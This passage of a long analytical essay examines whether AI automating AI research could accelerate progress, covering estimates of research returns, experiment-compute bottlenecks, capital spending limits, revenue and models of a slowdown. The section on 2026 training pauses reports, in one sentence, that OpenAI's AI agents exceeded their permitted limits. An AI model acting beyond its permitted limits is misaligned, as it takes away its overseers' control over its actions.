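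Even this estimate is uncertain. It is not significantly below 1, the value that matters most if AI does the research. Developers may also have run more tests when progress looked likely, in which case the tests did not cause all of the progress that followed. And the number of Stockfish tests measures computer time more than human thought.

Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the figures that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy. They put *r* at about 0.25, close to the original 0.3, but found that the number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of data were therefore worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that additional researchers had no effect. Few people believe that, but the reasons for rejecting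 it have to come from outside this dataset.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, so they used the Bayesian method for these. They measured effort by the number of people who published in each field.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | *r*, median | *r*, 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
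| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under fixed constraints. In reinforcement learning, efficiency means learning from fewer attempts.

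Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it rests on the weakest data. The two-year doubling time combines a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual Moore's law assumption that hardware doubles every two years.

Later estimates for AI are no more precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values between 0.8 and 4 for software, including 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21).

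A rough calculation for AI companies shows why. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.4-fold a year, while compute for experiments accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Both rates are within the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The natural logarithm of effort then grows by about 1.09 a year. If better methods make AI three times as efficient each year, *r* is ln(3)/1.09, or about 1.0. If the gain is tenfold, *r* is 2.1, and if it is 1.5-fold, *r* is 0.4. The previous section's estimates of progress in methods span this range.

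### When AI supplies the research effort

Until recently, AI companies could increase research effort only by hiring people and buying computers. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. When methods become twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so effort *S* rises in proportion to efficiency *A*. Putting this into the idea production function gives

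growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

If *r* is above 1 (λ is greater than β), each improvement raises the growth rate. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if *r* is exactly 1, progress stays exponential. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year and λ is 1.

| Doubling | Months at *r* = 0.825 | Months at *r* = 1 | Months at *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
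| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.9 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 3rd | 16.1 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 5th | 21.6 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 10th | 45 | 12 | 1.5 |
| All ten | 254 | 120 | 52 |

If *r* is 0.825, each doubling takes about 16 per cent longer than the last, and if *r* is 1.5, each takes about 21 per cent less time. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, take 21 years at the lower value and a little over four at the higher. Both values are well within the range of published estimates.

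Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. With a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last at an *r* of 0.825, and 1.6 times as long at 1.5. Even when the feedback is too weak to cause acceleration, it turns a steep slowdown into a mild one.

*r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how much it does so also depends on λ. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. With those values, each doubling would take only about 6 per cent longer than the last. A low λ weakens the effect of extra effort, but at a given *r* it comes with a low β, so the difficulty of finding ideas also rises more slowly.

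The equation can't hold indefinitely. At an *r* of 1.5, efficiency would double infinitely many times, and so become infinite, in less than five years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the generation time, the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero, but developers need time to train a model, test it and put it to work on the next one. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

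### The need for experiments

AI systems that do research also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A company with ten times as many capable researchers, human or artificial, could not run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

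One can add this to the feedback calculation by treating research effort as a product of two inputs, as Douglas and Verstyuk do:

effort = (research labour)^*s* × (compute for experiments)^(1−*s*)

If compute for experiments stays fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, effort grows only with *A*^*s*, and progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/*s*. Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.8 for labour raises this threshold from 1 to 1.25. The exponent of one third suggested by the salary figures raises it to 3, and only SAT solvers have a median that high in the table of software fields. If *r* is 1.5 and λ is 1, each doubling would take 9 per cent less time than the last with an exponent of 0.8, but 26 per cent more with an exponent of one third.

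The product form may still overstate how much labour can help. It assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but researchers may need a minimum number of experiments to learn whether an idea works. If so, extra labour without more compute would eventually achieve nothing. Two of the nine economists on the Cunningham paper had earlier tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

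Better methods could relieve the shortage if they also let researchers run the same experiment on fewer chips. How much this helps depends on the size of the experiments. If researchers have to keep testing on models near the frontier, their experiments will grow with the models.

Acceleration can also fade because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps of training each take half of the compute and AI makes only one of them more efficient. If that step then needs a tenth as much compute, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if it needs none, the total is still 50. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. Some of the easy targets also have hard limits. For example, software that already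 uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Compute can grow as AI improves, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. The paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models research as a network of sectors, where automation can offset diminishing returns in two ways: progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The second way works through investment, so if AI progress accelerated because companies could afford ever more computers, returns per dollar could still be falling.

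### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The calculations so far treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

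In one model, research accelerates by itself only if AI becomes cheaper to run and able to do more tasks, both fast enough. If AI becomes cheaper but can't do new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, a fixed number of computers has to cover more work, and the supply of research labour does not grow.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both returns have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, then divides the logarithm of that gain by the logarithm of staff growth at AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

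To measure capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He then estimates how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the return to capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

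This second figure depends on strong assumptions. The spread of task lengths comes from the 96 tasks METR uses to test models, and those tasks may not resemble a researcher's working week. The calculation also assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, though by definition AI fails half the time on tasks at the horizon.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1, though he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The share depends most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

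His model leaves out compute for experiments, which he names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Leaving it out also affects the historical estimate. If the logarithm of research effort grew by 1.09 a year, as in the rough calculation above, instead of the 0.86 he takes from staff numbers, the return to efficiency would drop from 1.07 to about 0.85.

### What the figures from 2026 indicate

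AI companies have begun to publish data on how much research their models do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its AI research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

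Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks AI cannot do limit research output, however cheaply it does the rest. Under his central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, fully automating 26 per cent of the work could raise output to at most about 2.2 times what the staff would produce alone. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the limit is 1.35 times. The real gain was probably smaller, since Claude led this work under supervision and did not do all of it.

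Faster research also speeds up only one source of progress, better methods. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that physical compute supplies 56 per cent of the growth in effective compute. At that share, if methods improved 1.9 times as fast as before, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, effective compute would grow only about 1.4 times as fast. Even the threefold speed-up that METR considers possible would not quite double the overall pace.

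One reading of OpenAI's data points in a similar direction. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam finds that performance on the company's real research tasks is flat. These figures also come from the company itself and cover only the tasks it chose to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

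The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty. In a staff note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up research much if the experiments still take as long.

Even if the loop became strong enough, its effects might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills that help improve algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge. A measure based on coding or mathematics would then show an acceleration that most businesses would not notice.

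The most important missing figure is how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. Without it, economists may soon misread research productivity in AI, because they usually measure effort by staff or wages. Suppose a company keeps its staff constant, adds enough AI labour to quadruple its total research effort, and doubles its rate of progress. Its progress per employee would double even though its progress per unit of total effort had halved.

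## How long spending can keep growing, and what a slowdown would do

AI systems that do research need compute, as human researchers do, and somebody has to pay for it. Premise 3 of the pessimistic case is that the input cannot keep growing by a large factor every year for long. No exponential trend lasts forever, so the premise adds little without a date by which growth must slow and the rate it will fall to.

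### How fast each input is growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of statistics last updated in November, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis from May. The rate for capital spending comes from the companies' own figures.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
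| Cost of training the largest models | 3.5-fold |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4-fold |
| Electric power of OpenAI's data centres, 2023–2025 | about 3-fold |
| Computing power of all the world's AI chips, 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Capital spending by the four largest buyers, 2025–2026 | about 1.8-fold |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

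Training compute has grown at roughly the product of yearly growth in cost and yearly improvement in chips (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. If spending on training stopped growing, compute could still grow about 1.5-fold a year as long as chips kept improving.

The fivefold rate is a long-run average, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. It may not describe the newest models, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

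The largest developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so their share of the total has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute cannot grow much faster than the total.

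Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and it expects runs to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that aren't worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

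### The year in which spending would pass American output

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the four largest buyers of AI data centres and chips. The Financial Times put their combined capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. By October their forecasts totalled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to the technology commentator Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

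Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at about 3 per cent of the United States' yearly output, which implies a total of roughly $33 trillion. The table extends the 77 per cent growth rate from 2026.

| Year | Spending by the four companies, in trillions of dollars | Share of today's American output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 7% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 22% |
| 2032 | 22.3 | 68% |
| 2033 | 39.5 | 120% |

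At its present growth rate, spending would pass today's output in 2033, or in 2034 if output grew by 5 per cent a year. Spending growth must slow well before then, but on this arithmetic it could stay close to the present rate for another two or three years.

Keeping the largest developers' compute growing fourfold a year would be even harder once they could no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute. If chips provided 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, the whole industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass today's US GDP in 2031. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

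### Limits of money

Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital spending. Fitzgerald reports that the four buyers' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70 per cent from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies can't pay for much more spending growth by diverting profits from other uses, as they could in 2023, so they need higher earnings or outside funding.

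Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have begun to borrow, issuing $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report. The report also cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with negative cash flow of about $163 billion.

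Forecasts of record spending can imply slower growth. If Bank of America's estimate covers the same four companies, their spending would grow by about 60 per cent in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, which would mean growth of about 37 per cent. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and to fall in 2029.

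Existing contracts would make it harder for companies to cut spending suddenly than gradually. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. Not all of this money is for AI chips, and the contracts run for several years, but they oblige the company to keep spending even if its view of AI changes.

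### Limits of power, chips and text

Equipment shortages can slow growth even when companies have the money. Microsoft spent $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, and said suppliers had delivered computing capacity late. Epoch AI also reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, a sign that demand had exceeded supply.

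Electric power cannot triple every year for long either. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. At that rate they would need about 150 gigawatts in 2029. That is more power than all American households use, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies a million American homes. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to above 10 gigawatts in 2027.

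A single training run needs much less power than a company's whole fleet of data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts and expects that the American grid could support runs of about 10. It also expects that chip production could allow a model trained with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, while present growth would require only 10,000 times. Both conclusions depend on continued investment, which the report considers a major uncertainty.

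The report is less consistent about how much growth is possible. Its summary says that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits, but its main text says that growth could continue at the present rate of fivefold a year, which it says is roughly a 3,000-fold increase. A 125-fold increase over five years is only about 2.6-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up research, also expects growth of about 2.5-fold a year, because it assumes that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold over a decade before power and other limits stop them.

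Developers may run short of text sooner. The safety report estimates that the public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are already close to that size. Video could supply a hundred to a thousand times as many tokens, but a frame of video usually contains less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also write their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without such checks, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

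Money therefore seems a more likely limit than power or chips for the next few years. The limits interact, though, because scarce chips and hurried construction make each unit of compute more expensive.

### The forecast in *AI and Compute*

People have predicted the end of this growth before. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that deep learning would soon be unable to keep using more compute because of the cost of training, the limited supply of chips and the engineering difficulties of very large runs. They wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun".

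They extended a trend OpenAI had measured from 2012 to 2018, when the compute used by record-breaking models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew nearly 12-fold a year. On that trend, a single model at the end of 2025 would have needed every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. They were right that this could not happen. Doubling every 3.4 months would have increased compute about 200,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, whereas fivefold growth a year gives about 3,000-fold.

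But they also report that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the famous image recognition network of 2012, which suggests a different trend. That is average growth of about 5.3-fold a year over eight years, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the years since. The fastest growth had ended by 2022, but compute kept growing at its average rate since 2012 for years afterwards.

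Two years later, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, forecast almost the opposite. It thought private companies could pay for models with about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, without government money or a breakthrough in chip design. Companies have spent far more than seemed likely in 2022. That underestimate is a reason for caution about any exact date for the end of the boom, but it doesn't make 77 per cent growth more sustainable.

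### Falling technical returns and financial returns

Investors care about revenue, and a small technical gain can be worth a lot of money. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent gives it the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. If customers pay for AI as they pay for people, by working time, the longer tasks could be worth ten times as much.

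The figure of 693 steps depends on errors being independent and the model never correcting itself. The real length will be shorter if errors make further errors more likely, and longer if the model notices and repairs its mistakes. In the running-total experiment, models that reasoned before answering did not repeat their earlier mistakes the way other models did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best.

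The costs in this argument are much less favourable. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, reason that the error rate should fall roughly in proportion to the reducible loss. On the two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, cutting errors tenfold would take between about 400,000 and 3 million times as much compute. A tenfold increase in task length would hardly justify that increase in compute.

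Measurements suggest much better returns to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year, and estimated that methods had improved 3.5-fold a year. Those figures imply that, with methods unchanged, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute is about ln(3.3)/(ln(3.3) + ln(3.5)), or 0.49. A tenfold longer horizon would then take about 110 times as much compute.

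An elasticity of 0.49 still means diminishing returns, since doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by only about 40 per cent. But a company pays for a training run once and can sell the resulting model to millions of customers. If a longer horizon lets the model do jobs that earlier models could not, both the number of paying customers and the value of each job may grow. Falling technical returns therefore do not imply falling financial returns, though investors then need demand to grow faster.

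Competition also affects who earns the money. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI. The first checks the program every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so cheaper models eventually become nearly as good for this engineer as the most expensive ones. The second wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible and can keep benefiting from larger models. Developers can recover the cost of ever-larger training runs more easily from customers like the second engineer. With customers like the first, any lead developers buy will disappear as competitors get better chips and methods.

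### When revenue can pay for the next increase

Revenue can support growing spending as long as it grows at least as fast and covers the company's other costs. An imaginary developer, for example, might spend $10 billion on compute, earn $15 billion and triple its spending every year.

| Year | Compute spending, in billions of dollars | Revenue if it triples | Revenue if it grows 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
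| 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 26 |
| 2 | 90 | 135 | 45 |
| 3 | 270 | 405 | 78 |

In the first case, revenue always covers the cost of compute. In the second, where the elasticity of revenue to spending is one half, revenue falls short by $4 billion in year one and $192 billion in year three. Outside investors would have to cover this shortfall, which grows faster than the spending.

Spending also has to come before the revenue. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so if capital spending grows by 77 per cent a year, this year's spending is about three times what companies spent on the centres that are now opening. Low or negative cash flow is therefore normal in a fast expansion and can happen even when the older data centres are profitable. But investors have to trust that the future revenue will come.

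Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its spending on compute. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. These figures are unaudited. Annualised revenue also projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it is a poor guide to what a company will earn if growth slows. Revenue of $45 billion would equal only about 6 per cent of the four large buyers' capital spending for 2026, although those buyers have many other customers.

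OpenAI published charts in which its compute and unaudited revenue both roughly tripled each year. It said that more compute leads to better models, more customers and then more revenue. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, so revenue would have to triple again to keep up.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord accepts the numbers but doubts that more compute caused the higher revenue. If it had, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would have to be almost exactly one, and stay there while OpenAI moved from larger models to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue lets the company afford more compute. He also doubts that revenue would have risen tenfold if OpenAI had bought ten times as much compute in one of those years.

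Spending on compute is sustainable as long as revenue keeps growing with it, whichever causes the other. The direction of causation matters once customers stop buying more. If revenue pays for compute but compute adds little revenue, a company cannot make up for weak demand by buying more compute. Fogelson and colleagues judge that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the investment, but they don't assume that it will continue to.

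### Models of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues offer the most explicit forecast of what slower growth in compute would do. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from an idea production function in which compute for experiments is the only research input. When growth is steady, the two parts combine into

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + *r*) × growth rate of compute

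Here γ is the elasticity of the horizon to effective compute, and *r* is the returns to research effort. If both are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in the horizon within families, or 95 per cent after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data. But the researchers do not consider the test decisive. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

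They then applied the formula to OpenAI's plans, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The table gives the year in which AI could complete a task that takes a person a month.

| Success rate | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| 80 per cent | 7 years later than on the old trend |

The delay is longer for the more demanding standard because models reach it later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slow period.

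The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether better methods need ever more compute, as assumed here. Suppose compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, but methods keep improving 3.5-fold a year. With the same γ, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about a quarter instead of a half. We can't tell from the historical data which case is right, because compute and methods grew steadily together.

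METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is closer to the milder case. METR expects limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. It also expects AI systems to speed up research once they can handle tasks of tens of hours, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

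Their dates are also based on a horizon that doubles every seven months. If the faster doubling that METR has measured since 2023 continued, both the original and the delayed dates would be earlier.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose that newly installed computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year when spending levels off. Chips still improve 1.49-fold a year, and the old ones keep running. Total computing power then grows about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with the rate approaching 1.49-fold. This slowdown is gentler than in the earlier freeze formula, which held effort itself constant. If developers' research compute grew in step with the total, the horizon would eventually grow at a little under half its old rate, according to the formula of Whitfill and colleagues.

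Ord expects a slowdown of roughly this size for different reasons. He thinks scaling will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, because pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are each becoming expensive to extend. He expected only a small effect in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not show a slowdown in 2026, which is consistent with both his forecast and the view that there will be no slowdown. He warns that progress on benchmarks may hide a slowdown, since developers concentrate reinforcement learning on skills that are easy to check and benchmark scores may not account for how much each answer costs.

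The safety report does not choose between outcomes. In its scenario of slower progress, investors see lower returns just as shortages of hardware and energy make scaling harder. The report compares this to antibiotics, where discoveries came quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then became rarer. Its scenario of continued progress, which it compares to Moore's law, assumes that compute and data keep growing until 2030. Much of the difference between these two scenarios is in the supply of inputs, which researchers can observe earlier than they can observe a limit of the technology.

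### The training pauses of 2026

If progress depends on growing compute, it should slow when companies stop training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It announced a wider pause in September. It took these steps for safety reasons, after its AI agents exceeded their permitted limits.

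The August pause was too short for its effect to be measured. Compute grows fivefold a year, so two weeks of growth add about 6 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about half a point in two weeks, far less than the margin of error for a single model.

A company can also pause training without cutting its compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, divides a company's compute between serving customers, advancing the frontier and safety research, which compete for the same chips. A company that stops a training run can use those chips to serve customers or do safety research. The large buyers kept building data centres and set a spending record in the quarter that included the August pause.

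Safety pauses complicate the comparison further because companies pause when their models become unusually capable or behave dangerously, which may follow a period of fast progress. Companies may also withhold a finished model from the public. Public scores would then stop rising even though the company's best model had improved, and anyone looking only at released models would mistake caution for diminishing returns.

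A longer slowdown in compute would be a better test. If the leading developers' compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year because they could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, progress would slow by about a fifth under the formula of Whitfill and colleagues. If the same proportion held for the Epoch Capabilities Index, its yearly gain would fall from 14 points to about 11. After three years the best model would be nearly 9 points below the old trend, enough to detect despite the uncertainty in any one score. Researchers would also need to know how much AI labour the companies had added, because it could hide part of the effect.
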